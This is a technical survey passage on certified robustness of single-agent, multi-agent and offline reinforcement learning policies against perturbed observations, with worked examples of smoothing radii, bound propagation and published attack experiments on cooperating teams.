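# Certified Robustness to Perturbed Observations in Multi-Agent and Offline Reinforcement Learning

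## Background: certificates for one agent, cooperating teams, and learning from fixed data

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to act by using rewards. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment's current state, its policy maps the observation to an action, and the environment gives a reward and moves to its next state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and a tiny change to its input, such as an image or a sensor reading, can drastically change its output if someone chooses the change for that purpose. Certified robustness methods for policies seek a guaranteed limit on how much an attacker who alters the agent's observations by no more than a stated amount can change its actions or lower its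 return.

Researchers first worked out such limits for a single agent that they could run for as many test episodes as they liked. The first certificates for two harder cases, cooperating teams and policies learned from fixed data, date from 2022 and 2023 and build on the single-agent tools. In a cooperating team, one agent's altered observation can disrupt the others, and there may be no environment for testing a policy learned from fixed data.

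### The attacker, and two things to certify

At time t the environment is in state s_t. The attacker adds a perturbation δ_t to the agent's observation, and the agent takes the action π(s_t + δ_t). The environment then moves on from the true s_t, so the attack affects it only through the agent's action. An attacker with no limit could replace the observation outright, so the theory caps the size of δ_t, most often by its ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) and sometimes by its ℓ∞ norm (the largest change in any one coordinate). The cap can be a limit ε on each step or a budget B on the Euclidean length of all the episode's perturbations joined into one vector. An attacker who uses the full ε at each of H steps reaches a total length of ε√H.

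*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out two criteria for certifying a policy against such an attacker. An action certificate gives, for one state s, a radius r such that π(s + δ) = π(s) for every perturbation δ of size at most r. A return certificate gives a lower bound on the return under any perturbation within the limit. Depending on the method, this bound holds in expectation, at a stated percentile or absolutely. Both certificates differ from empirical robustness, which is performance under the particular attacks tried and can fail under a stronger one.

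Action certificates imply a return certificate if the environment is deterministic and the certified radius exceeds ε at every step of an episode, because the attacker then cannot change any action or the return. One uncertified step breaks this argument, since the agent may then reach states that nobody has checked. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also object that steps do not matter equally. In the Atari game Pong, the paddle's movements are important while the ball approaches and nearly irrelevant while it flies away, so a guarantee for every action is stricter than necessary. They certify the return directly and let individual actions change.

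### Randomized smoothing

The first of the two basic tools comes from image classification. Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and answer with the class that f returns most often. This majority answer defines a new classifier g, the smoothed one. Suppose that under the noise f returns class A with probability at least pA and any other class with probability at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g still returns A under every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

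R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.282 and −1.282, and R is 0.05 × 2.563, or about 0.128.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noise cloud. Consider all classifiers that return A with probability pA around the clean input. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of hypothesis testing, the one least likely to return A around the shifted input has a hyperplane perpendicular to δ as its boundary, with A on one side. A share pA of the clean cloud lies on the A side. Shifting the cloud towards the hyperplane by ‖δ‖ leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) on that side, which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). No larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone, because the classifier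 being certified could be this worst case.

The argument assumes nothing about f, so the method works for networks of any size. But nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling, and the certificate then holds with a stated confidence. Even if all n noisy copies of an input land in class A, the best lower bound on pA at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, this caps the radius at about 1.5σ for 100 samples and 2.5σ for 1,000. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the input harder to classify. On ImageNet photographs, their best classifier for radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For radius 3 they needed σ = 1, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%.

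Wu and colleagues extended the radius to Q-learning. In Q-learning, a network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-values are not probabilities, so they average each action's Q-value over the noise and rescale the average by the range from Vmin to Vmax in which the values lie. The rescaled values of the best action and the runner-up replace pA and pB. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sampled states and clip the network's output to it, so the guarantee holds even when the range is poorly estimated.

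The resulting radii can be very small, because good and second-best actions often have similar values. If Q-values run from 0 to 10, the two best averages are 6.0 and 5.5, and σ is still 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.253 − 0.126), or about 0.0064, a twentieth of the figure in the classifier example. Sampling error shrinks the radius further, because the method subtracts a margin from the best value and adds it to the runner-up. With 10,000 noise samples and a one-sided confidence level of 95% for each value, the radius drops to 0.0033. With 1,000 samples, the two margins overlap and there is no certificate. Cohen and colleagues' classifier can abstain in such a case, but an agent in the middle of an episode has to act, so Wu and colleagues' agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and some of its steps go uncertified.

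Wu and colleagues applied this to policies from nine training methods. In the road-crossing game Freeway, RadialRL, which optimises against worst-case perturbations, had the largest radii at every noise level. In Pong, the radii for all methods rose and fell periodically with the flight of the ball.

### Bound propagation

Smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies a noisy version of it, whereas bound propagation uses the weights to certify the network itself. It starts with an interval for each input, computes an interval that must contain each first-layer unit's value, and repeats this for each later layer through to the output.

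As an example, suppose a small network receives the observation (1.0, 0.5) and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, so x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The first hidden unit computes 2·x1 − x2, which lies between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The second computes x1 − 2·x2, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Each unit then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so h1 lies in [1.2, 1.8] and h2 in [0, 0.3]. If the Q-value of action a is h1 − h2 and that of action b is h2 + 0.5, the first lies in [0.9, 1.8] and the second in [0.5, 0.8]. The lowest possible value of a is above the highest possible value of b, so no perturbation within the limit can make the agent switch from a to b. This guarantee is deterministic, with no confidence level, because the procedure uses no sampling.

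If the attacker can instead move each coordinate by up to 0.2, the same steps give [0.3, 2.1] for action a and [0.5, 1.1] for action b. The intervals overlap, so the certificate fails. But a direct calculation shows that a beats b by at least 0.4 everywhere in the input box, so the action is safe. The interval bounds are too loose to show this because they combine the lowest h1 with the highest h2, and no single observation produces both. A failed bound is therefore not evidence that an attack exists. The slack also tends to grow with network depth, which is why later methods carry linear functions of the input through the layers instead of intervals. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could find no method of this family shown to work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

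*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how CARRL, an early defence for Q-learning agents, uses this tool. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over a ball around the observation and picks the action with the highest bound. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong.

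### From one action to a whole episode

In policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, the agent adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to its observation at each step of run time and acts on the result, without voting or averaging. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode and can distribute it across steps in any way, for instance by saving it for when the ball nears the paddle in a game like Pong.

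Take any yes-or-no event about an episode, such as a return of at least 100, and let p be its probability when the smoothed policy plays without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any attacker with budget B the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With p = 0.9 and B = σ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 0.61. It falls to one half when B = 0.128, the radius from the earlier example.

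The bound also limits how far an attack can raise an event's probability, from p′ in the clean setting to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) + B/σ). This gives a lower bound on each percentile of the return under attack. Set p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) and let y be the p′-th percentile of the clean return. Under attack, the return is y or less with probability at most p, so its p-th percentile is at least y. For example, to certify the median against a budget of σ, one runs the smoothed policy many times without an attacker and takes roughly the 16th percentile of the returns, minus an allowance for sampling error.

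The allowance limits the budget that can be certified, however good the policy. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, sampling can't give a lower bound on the reward at a percentile much below 0.03%, so a certificate for the median can cover a budget of at most about 3.4σ. To bound the mean, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula at every reward level and integrate.

This setting needs a new theorem because the attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing the agent's earlier actions. If the attacker had to fix all perturbations before the episode began, the attack would only shift the joint Gaussian noise of all H steps by a fixed vector, and the classifier proof would apply unchanged. But the agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second perturbation, for example by perturbing only if the noise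 has not already done the damage. The distribution of noisy observations under attack is then no longer a shifted copy of the clean one, so the classifier proof does not apply.

Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by replacing the attacker with simpler ones that do at least as much harm. For any attacker who randomises, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm, and spending the whole budget never weakens the worst case. They then work backwards through the episode. Given the history up to any step, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian, so the worst case depends on a perturbation's length and not its direction. They can therefore merge the last perturbation into the one before it, and repeat until the whole budget is in a single coordinate at the first step. This leaves the one-dimensional shift from the classifier proof. Adapting can make an attack stronger in a given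 game, but it cannot push the result below the bound. The proof requires the attacker to commit to each perturbation before that step's noise is drawn. They also give a one-step game that attains the bound exactly.

They tested the method on Cartpole (balancing a pole), Mountain Car, Freeway and a one-point version of Pong. In Pong and Cartpole, the certified mean return, which holds against every attacker within the budget, was higher than what undefended agents achieved under one actual attack. On a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the certificate gave no useful guarantee. The bound must hold even for games in which one early perturbation spoils every later reward, so it is loose for Pong, where the points hardly affect one another. To damage the average point, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, but the noise the agent can tolerate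 in each frame does not grow with it. If the attacker is instead limited to a perturbation of ε per step, the total budget B grows with the square root of the episode length. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, an episode of 100 steps gives B/σ = 1, and one of 10,000 steps gives B/σ = 10, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

Wu and colleagues reached the same percentile formula in the same month, with ε√H in place of B. Their proof treats the sequence of perturbations as a fixed vector, so *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) describes CROP as covering only attackers who do not adapt. But an adaptive attacker who stays within ε at each step also stays within ε√H in total, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues supports the same value for the same noisy policy. CROP also has a bound on the mean return, based on how fast a smoothed function can change. This bound is much looser, and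 once ε√H reaches σ, it subtracts about 80% of the range between the lowest and highest possible return.

The most exact of the CROP certificates uses a tree search instead of noise over episodes. For a deterministic environment, Wu and colleagues compute which actions an attacker of strength ε could induce at each state, branch into all of them, and take the lowest return in the resulting tree. The result does not depend on the attacker's strategy, because the tree includes every action that any such perturbation could cause. However, the number of states to explore can grow exponentially. On Freeway the bound often matched the return under a real attack, while on Pong it was non-zero only for small perturbations.

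Later work has refined the return bound for one agent. ReCePS replaces the attacker's set of perturbations with the set of episode distributions within a certain statistical distance of the clean one, and finds the lowest mean return in that set by convex optimisation. This extends certificates to perturbations with a limited ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and to attackers who alter a limited number of actions. Mu and colleagues also report tighter ℓ2 bounds than policy smoothing gives, most clearly on Freeway at larger budgets. They credit their use of the whole distribution of returns, which policy smoothing splits at thresholds. For Gaussian noise, this can explain only part of the gain. A one-step game whose return falls steadily as the first noise coordinate grows attains the policy smoothing bound at every threshold at once, so a real gain must come from the spacing of the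 thresholds or the treatment of sampling error.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues built on ReCePS to bound the exponential utility of the return, a risk-averse measure that penalizes variable returns as well as low ones. In their experiments, some risk aversion during training raised the certified bounds, but too much lowered them again.

### Cooperating teams

A team is usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. There are n agents and one true state s. Agent i receives only its own observation o_i, a partial view of s, and chooses an action a_i based on what it has observed and done so far. The environment moves to its next state according to the joint action (a_1, …, a_n), and the team receives a single reward. The team return is the sum of these rewards. Because agents have no individual rewards, one cannot tell from the return alone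 whose mistake lowered it. In some teams the agents also exchange messages, which an attacker can target as well as the observations.

The standard approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the true state and everyone's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Learning individual rules from a shared reward is difficult, and value decomposition is the common solution. Each agent has its own network Q_i, and the team's joint value Q_tot is a function of the individual values. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the individual values, Q_tot = Q_1 + … + Q_n. QMIX combines them with a second network whose weights depend on the true state and are never negative, so Q_tot cannot fall when any Q_i rises.

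In both constructions, if every agent picks the action with its own highest Q_i, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot. Execution and action certificates therefore need only the individual networks. Tools for one agent apply to each Q_i in turn, but a guarantee for the team has to hold for all of them together, which makes smoothing difficult for teams. The mixing network can estimate how much a given agent's error lowers the team's return. This learned estimate is not a certificate, because a return certificate for the team has to account for what the other agents do after the error, in states they would otherwise not have reached.

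### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset, without a simulator or trial and error. Another policy, such as a human driver or an older controller, collected the data as transitions (s, a, r, s′), each made up of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Corrupting this dataset is called poisoning. In the attacks described above, the attacker instead alters observations after training, when the policy has already learned from clean data.

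Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions that are missing from a fixed dataset. Its training target for a transition is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′. Suppose the dataset contains only one action in s′, with a true value of 1, and the network assigns 3 to an action that was never taken there. The maximum is then 3, which inflates the target for s and, in turn, the targets for earlier states. The final policy therefore favours an action that the data give no evidence for. An agent that could interact with the environment would try the action and correct the estimate. Offline methods can't do this, so they usually hold the policy close to the recorded actions or push down the values of unrecorded ones.

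How serious the problem is depends on coverage, the degree to which the dataset contains the states and actions that the new policy would visit. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy would visit a pair to how often the data contain it. If the ratio is infinite for some pair, collecting more data of the same kind will not show what happens there.

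Losing access to the environment affects some certificates more than others. An action certificate needs only the network and an observation, so smoothing and bound propagation both work offline as usual, though the certified action may be a bad one. Return certificates are harder to obtain. The percentile bound of Kumar and colleagues requires thousands of clean episodes of the smoothed policy, and the tree search in CROP requires an environment to branch in. Offline, the clean return has to be estimated from other policies' data. The smoothing noise makes this harder, because a smoothed policy sometimes takes actions that the original would have avoided and that the data may not contain.

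## Attack experiments: how one agent's altered observation harms the whole team

An attacker who alters only one agent's observation can make a whole cooperating team lose. Since 2020, researchers have measured this damage by attacking trained teams in simulation. Their results describe empirical robustness and also indicate what a certificate for a team would have to cover.

### How the error spreads

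In every team, one way the harm can spread is through the environment. Agent i sees o_i + δ instead of o_i and takes a different action, so the environment moves to a different next state. Its teammates then receive correct observations of a state that would not otherwise have occurred. Action certificates for the teammates do not prevent this, because the new state may be far from the one they would have faced and call for different actions.

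If the agents communicate, the error can reach teammates before the environment changes, because the victim computes its message from the altered observation and its teammates may act on that message. The attacker needs no access to the communication channel. Message ablation, in which an agent votes over many small subsets of the messages it receives, aims to limit the harm from errors that spread this way.

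An altered observation can keep affecting an agent through its memory. Agents with a partial view often use recurrent networks, which carry a summary h of past observations from step to step. Suppose the update is h_t = 0.9·h_{t−1} + o_t and the attacker adds 0.5 to one observation. Ten steps later, the memory is still off by 0.17, even if every later observation is clean. An action certificate that assumes the memory is correct can therefore fail if the attacker altered an earlier observation.

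The last route comes from training, because agents that learn together adapt to teammates who choose well. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) points out that joint value networks like QMIX's learn on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so their estimates are unreliable once one agent misbehaves. *Model and Method*, which proposes attacks during training, adds that attacks on finished policies may exaggerate the harm, because the learner had no chance to anticipate an attacker. This caveat matters less for certificates, which apply to policies that have finished training.

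### Which observations the attacker may alter

A certificate for a team must specify which agents' observations the attacker can perturb and how the limit on perturbation size applies. Let δ_i be the perturbation of agent i's observation. The comparison below covers the main options for a team of six agents, with an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.1 and a subset of three victims.

| Attacker | Condition | Greatest length of all perturbations joined |
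|---|---|---|
| One agent | ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for one agent, zero for the rest | 0.100 |
| A subset of m agents | ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for m agents, zero for the rest | 0.173 (m = 3) |
| All agents, each with its own limit | ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every agent | 0.245 |
| All agents, one shared limit | √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_n‖²) ≤ ε | 0.100 |

A certificate against one attacker also covers any attacker with fewer options. A guarantee for all agents with separate limits therefore covers the other three cases at the same ε. A guarantee under a shared limit covers a full-strength attack on one agent but not on three. Dividing a shared radius by √n gives the separate limit for each of n agents, so a shared radius of 0.1 covers six agents at 0.041 each. Under the ℓ∞ norm, shared and separate limits are the same, because the largest change across the team is at most ε exactly when each agent's largest change is at most ε.

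*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) considers both a single radius for the joint action and a separate radius d_i for each agent. With separate radii, the team's radius is that of its least robust agent, D = min(d_1, …, d_n). If the agents do not communicate, the separate radii also determine which actions can change when the attacker picks any subset of victims. The return is harder to bound because the damage depends on how the victims' errors combine, and there are 20 ways to choose three victims out of six. An attacker might also switch victims during the episode.

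An attack experiment gives an upper bound on the team's worst-case return, up to sampling error, because the worst case is the minimum over all permitted perturbations and the attack is only one of them. The same upper bound holds against any attacker with more options. A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, so if a measured return falls below it by more than chance allows, the certificate is wrong. If an attack fails, the team may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the experiment doesn't show which.

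### One victim in a StarCraft team

Lin and colleagues describe their study as the first of cooperative learners under attack. They trained a QMIX team for a five-against-five StarCraft II battle, with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. The victim was one Stalker, which had a recurrent network and observed 96 features with values between −1 and 1.

The attacker first freezes the other four agents, treats them as part of the environment, and trains a policy for the victim that minimises the team's reward. The attacker then perturbs the victim's observation at each time step until the victim's own network picks the harmful policy's action. Some actions have such low Q-values that a perturbation rarely induces them, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty during training that steers the harmful policy away from them. They also altered features in pairs, because changing one feature tended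 to raise or lower the values of all actions together.

The attack cut the average team reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate to 0%. The abstract gives the clean win rate as 98.9%, but the results table gives it as 99.8%. Lin and colleagues found that altering the Stalker's observations lowered the reward almost as much as controlling its actions directly, by 10.62 compared with 10.65.

Most of this harm came from losing one unit. In another test, the controlled Stalker always took the action to which it assigned the lowest Q-value. In replays it walked out of the opponents' sight and stayed there, even after its team had been defeated. The reward was 10.52 and the win rate 1%, so the Stalker's absence alone accounts for about nine tenths of the largest drop. The learned policy did somewhat more damage. Its Stalker hid until the team was nearly beaten, then walked towards the opponents and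 died, and it sometimes lured teammates along. The experiment is strong evidence that a team of five needs every member in an even fight, but weaker evidence that one agent's bad observation corrupts its teammates' decisions.

The comparison with direct control also suggests a way to get a lower bound on the team's return. If agents don't exchange messages, perturbing one agent's observations affects the team only through that agent's actions, so it can do no more harm than choosing the worst possible actions for that agent. The exact minimum return under direct control would therefore be a return certificate against perturbations of any size to that agent's observations. The 9.35 that Lin and colleagues measured under direct control may be above this minimum, because training could have missed a more harmful policy.

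Their perturbations were also large. The 8.3 they report is an average ℓ1 norm, not a cap. Over 96 features, that implies an average ℓ2 norm of at least 0.85, more than six times the radius of 0.128 that smoothing gives at σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.9. A certificate of radius 0.128 could be valid for this Stalker while the attack still succeeded.

The same team looked much more robust under weaker attacks. It still won 28.7% of its games under a standard one-step gradient attack that targets no particular action, and 3.4% when the Stalker took random actions.

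### Attacks that use a learned model of the environment

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, replaced the harmful policy with a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the joint action. They fitted it to a million transitions recorded from the trained team and from random actions. They then chose a failure state, which for running robots was one with zero forward speed or, with no expert knowledge, the state that followed the lowest-reward transition in the data. At every step, the attack uses gradient descent to adjust the victim's observation so that the predicted next state is as close as possible to the failure state.

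Most of the teams were simulated robots with the joints divided among the agents. In Ant, each of four agents moves one leg. Each agent's actions affect the others very directly through the environment, because all four push the same body. In one episode, the attack on one leg's agent flipped the robot over, and the episode ended after 440 steps.

In Ant, with one victim and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the new attack reduced the team reward by 66% more than an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' attack, 503% more than Gaussian noise and 806% more than uniform noise. If the new attack lowered the team reward by 100 points, the other three would lower it by about 60, 17 and 11 points. Testing the robot with uniform noise alone would have shown about a ninth of the loss. With two victims and a limit of 0.025, the margins were similar.

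In a task with moving particles, the attack did only slightly better than noise with two victims but much better with three. The adapted attack of Lin and colleagues did poorly there because training never produced a policy that lowered the reward effectively. The prediction model could be crude: in Ant, models with test errors of 0.33 and 0.79 gave comparable attacks, compared with an error of 1.24 for an untrained network.

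Pham and colleagues also let the attacker choose the victims. At each step, a second network gives each agent a weight, the attack optimises the weights together with the perturbation, and the agents with the largest weights become the victims. On HalfCheetah, where six agents each control one joint of a running robot, choosing victims this way cut the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed agents and 80% more than attacking random ones.

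A simpler method tried every possible set of victims at each step and kept the one whose predicted next state was closest to failure. In most cases it did worse than attacking the best fixed set of agents throughout. An attacker who may switch victims can also keep the same ones, so the best switching attack is at least as strong as the best fixed one. The method did worse because it searched only one step ahead, so its result is not evidence of the team's robustness.

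### Robustness and recovery across 18 tasks

These studies each attacked a few teams, whereas Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments, covering 34 training configurations on 18 tasks with five random seeds and 27 test settings each. The tasks include robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. The observation attacks were Gaussian noise, a gradient attack that changes the victim's action distribution as much as possible at each step, and a learned attack trained to cause long-term harm. Each attack perturbed the observations of either all agents, with a limit of 0.1, or one agent, with a limit of 0.2.

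The configurations that performed best without an attack also tended to perform best under mild attacks. This relationship weakened as the attacks grew more severe, so a team's clean return is a poor predictor of its return under a strong attack.

Li and colleagues also conclude that robustness to attacks on all agents does not carry over to attacks on one agent. No theorem implies that it should, since neither of their two attackers can do everything the other can. Their statistical test shows that the correlations between these settings differ significantly from the others (p < 0.05), but not that they are zero, so it does not justify the word "uncorrelated" in their heading.

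Their other measure, resilience, helps separate the ways the harm spreads. They let an attack drive the team into a bad state, then stop the attack and measure the return from there. Any remaining loss comes from the altered state, because all observations are clean again. Some teams recovered well but failed under persistent noise, while others withstood the noise but could not recover from unusual states. A return certificate has to allow for both kinds of loss. The measure probably misses harm carried in agents' memory, though, because the default networks have none and each recovery test begins a new episode, when a recurrent agent would normally start with a blank memory.

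Tuning the training settings for each task, without any special defence, raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. Li and colleagues chose those settings using scores that included performance under the same attacks, so the gains may be smaller against other attacks.

### Safety violations that leave the reward intact

Some teams must obey safety constraints as well as earn reward. The environment also returns a cost, for example for collisions, and training aims to keep the expected total cost below a threshold. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked such teams by perturbing the observations of a randomly chosen subset of agents, each within its own limit. The attacker tries to raise the cost without lowering the reward, so that an operator who monitors only reward does not notice the attack.

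The MinMax attack uses a critic, a network that estimates the future cost or reward of a joint action. It searches for the victims' actions that maximize this estimate even if the unattacked teammates adjust their actions slightly to lower it, then perturbs the victims' observations to induce those actions. MinMax-C uses the cost critic, and MinMax-R uses the reward critic.

Teammates that see a dangerous state may correct for it, which would counteract the spread of harm from the attacked agent. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is exactly at its safety limit and the teammates' actions affect the cost, some small adjustment by the teammates offsets the increase in cost to first order. The proof does not show that trained agents make this adjustment. In a driving task, however, modelling the teammates' response brought the attack's predicted direction closer to their actual next change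 of action, especially when costs were high.

On a six-agent task in which robot hands reorient an object, with three victims and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06, a team trained with the algorithm MAPPO-Lag gave these averages:

| Attack | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| Largest change of action | 614.7 | 0.0 |
| Highest estimated reward | 641.0 | 9.4 |
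| Highest estimated cost | 623.5 | 18.6 |
| MinMax-R | 653.1 | 12.9 |
| MinMax-C | 626.6 | 21.4 |

The advantage of MinMax-C over the simpler cost attack is small compared with the reported spread of more than 9 in each. The contrast with the two attacks that use no critic is more important, because the team would have looked perfectly safe at this limit if tested only with those. For a team trained with another algorithm, MACPO, MinMax-C raised the cost from 66.1 to 129.8 while the reward rose from 526.3 to 537.6.

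Because the reward rose along with the cost, a return certificate could have held throughout these attacks, so guaranteeing safety requires a separate upper bound on the cost.

These figures also likely understate the worst case. Zhu and colleagues picked victims at random so that a lucky choice would not inflate their results, but a certificate against attacks on subsets of agents must hold for the most damaging subset. With two or three victims, the attack was strongest near a perturbation limit of 0.06 and did not always improve at larger limits. Since a larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, the true worst case cannot become less severe as the limit grows, so the measured attacks must fall short of it at some limits.

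Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the harm. If an attacker perturbs m agents for one step from state s, the expected future cost rises by at most

2m²εLc (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here L limits how fast any agent's action distribution changes with its observation, c scales the effect of one agent's action on the future cost, p is the highest probability of moving from s to an unsafe state, and γ is the discount factor. The bound is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of victims, m. The square arises because perturbing m agents shifts the distribution of their joint action by at most mLε, and changing their actions one at a time changes the estimated cost by at most m times the single-agent effect. For attacks that last the whole episode, an additional term grows with m³ε².

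The bound covers every perturbation within the limit, as a certificate must, but its constants L and c are assumptions. Zhu and colleagues do not compute them for the networks they attack. The bound would also be loose for long horizons. With L = c = 1, p = 0, γ = 0.99, three victims and ε = 0.06, it allows a rise of 107 from a single attacked step. To give a useful bound, a certificate has to get its constants from the trained policies, by sampling their actions or computing limits on their outputs.

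## Sampled certificates for each agent's action

Randomized smoothing needs no assumed constants because it samples the trained policy's actions. Mu and colleagues applied it to cooperating teams in a 2023 AAAI paper, which they describe as the first to certify such teams. They certify actions one state at a time and use a separate tree search to bound the team return. The team's radius is correct only if every agent's radius is correct, and each has its own chance of error.

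### From noisy votes to a radius for each agent

Mu and colleagues certify teams trained with VDN or QMIX. In a given state, they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every agent's observation and record the agents' joint action. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the smoothed policy takes the actions chosen most often.

Mu and colleagues count the votes for each agent's action separately. They reject the simplest method, which treats the joint action as a single class, like an image's label, and applies the smoothing formula to its vote share, because it gives every agent the same radius even when some are much more robust than others. It also gives smaller radii, because the noise is independent across agents and the joint action's share is therefore the product of the individual shares. Suppose each of four agents keeps its usual action in 90% of draws and otherwise switches to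 one alternative. The usual joint action then gets 65.6% of the votes and the runner-up gets 7.3%, so the radius is 0.93σ. With ten such agents it is 0.69σ. Counting votes separately gives every agent a radius of 1.28σ, regardless of team size.

Their method therefore counts the votes from the same 10,000 draws separately for each agent. For agent i, it computes a lower bound on the share of the leading action and an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, and the smoothing formula converts these bounds into a radius d_i. The smallest d_i is the team's radius. If all the d_i are correct, no agent's action changes even when an attacker perturbs every agent's observation by that amount at once, because each agent acts only on its own observation.

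CROP averages Q-values, so its radii are very small when the two highest Q-values are close. Counting votes also avoids this weakness. An action that wins 90% of the votes has a radius of 1.28σ even if its Q-value is barely above the runner-up's. When the votes do not establish a winner, Mu and colleagues set the agent's radius to zero.

### Errors add up over agents and steps

Each lower bound can fail with probability up to α, which Mu and colleagues set to 0.01. The chance that at least one bound fails can reach nα for n agents at a single step, and nTα over an episode of T steps. In Switch, one of their test games, four agents act for at most 100 steps, so an episode can involve up to 400 bounds. If each failed independently with probability 1%, at least one would fail in 98% of full-length episodes.

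The classical remedy is to divide α by the number of tests. Mu and colleagues find this too conservative and instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. For each agent, they test the null hypothesis that its leading action has a true vote share below one half. The p-value is the probability that the action would get at least as many votes as observed if its true share were exactly one half. If the p-value is small, they reject the null hypothesis and count the agent as certified.

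The method controls the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the n p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/n, and rejects the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. For four agents with p-values of 0.0001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.2, the limits at α = 0.01 are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first three agents pass. Testing each agent at α/4 would pass only the first.

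This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of any error. Suppose two of the four agents really have an even split and the other two have clear winners. The false discovery rate is 0.5%, but the chance of at least one false rejection is 1.5%. The procedure also runs separately in each state, so these chances accumulate over an episode. An attacker may need only one wrong certificate, and an expected error share of 1% allows for four on average among 400.

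The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gains very little in return. An agent needs about 5,117 of 10,000 votes to meet a limit of 0.01 and about 5,141 to meet 0.0025, so the procedure can only help agents whose counts fall between these. If such an agent's votes are split between two actions, its radius is below 0.007σ. If they are spread over several actions, the radius can be larger, but bounds on the winner's and runner-up's shares then certify it without a test against one half.

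The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not change the bounds that determine the radius. The proofs in Mu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, take each agent's bounds at confidence 1 − α and treat the agents one at a time. The chance that at least one of four radii in a state is wrong can therefore still reach 4%. Mu and colleagues mention lowering the level to α/n, which would limit the chance of any error in a state to α if applied to the bounds.

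The same 10,000 votes are also used to choose the leading action and to test it. If two actions each have a true share of one half, one will lead by chance, and the false pass rate will be twice the nominal rate. Cohen and colleagues avoid this in image classification by using a separate small sample to choose the class.

### Weighting the tests by importance

A change in one agent's action may not affect the team's reward. Mu and colleagues therefore multiply each p-value by an importance factor before running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They adapt the factor from COMA, a training method that estimates an agent's contribution by comparing the joint value with what it would be if that agent alone acted differently. For agent i and joint action a, it is

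IF_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b P_i(b) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b),

where P_i(b) is the share of noisy draws in which agent i takes action b. Under VDN the other agents' values cancel. The factor is then the value of the agent's leading action minus the average value of the actions it takes under noise.

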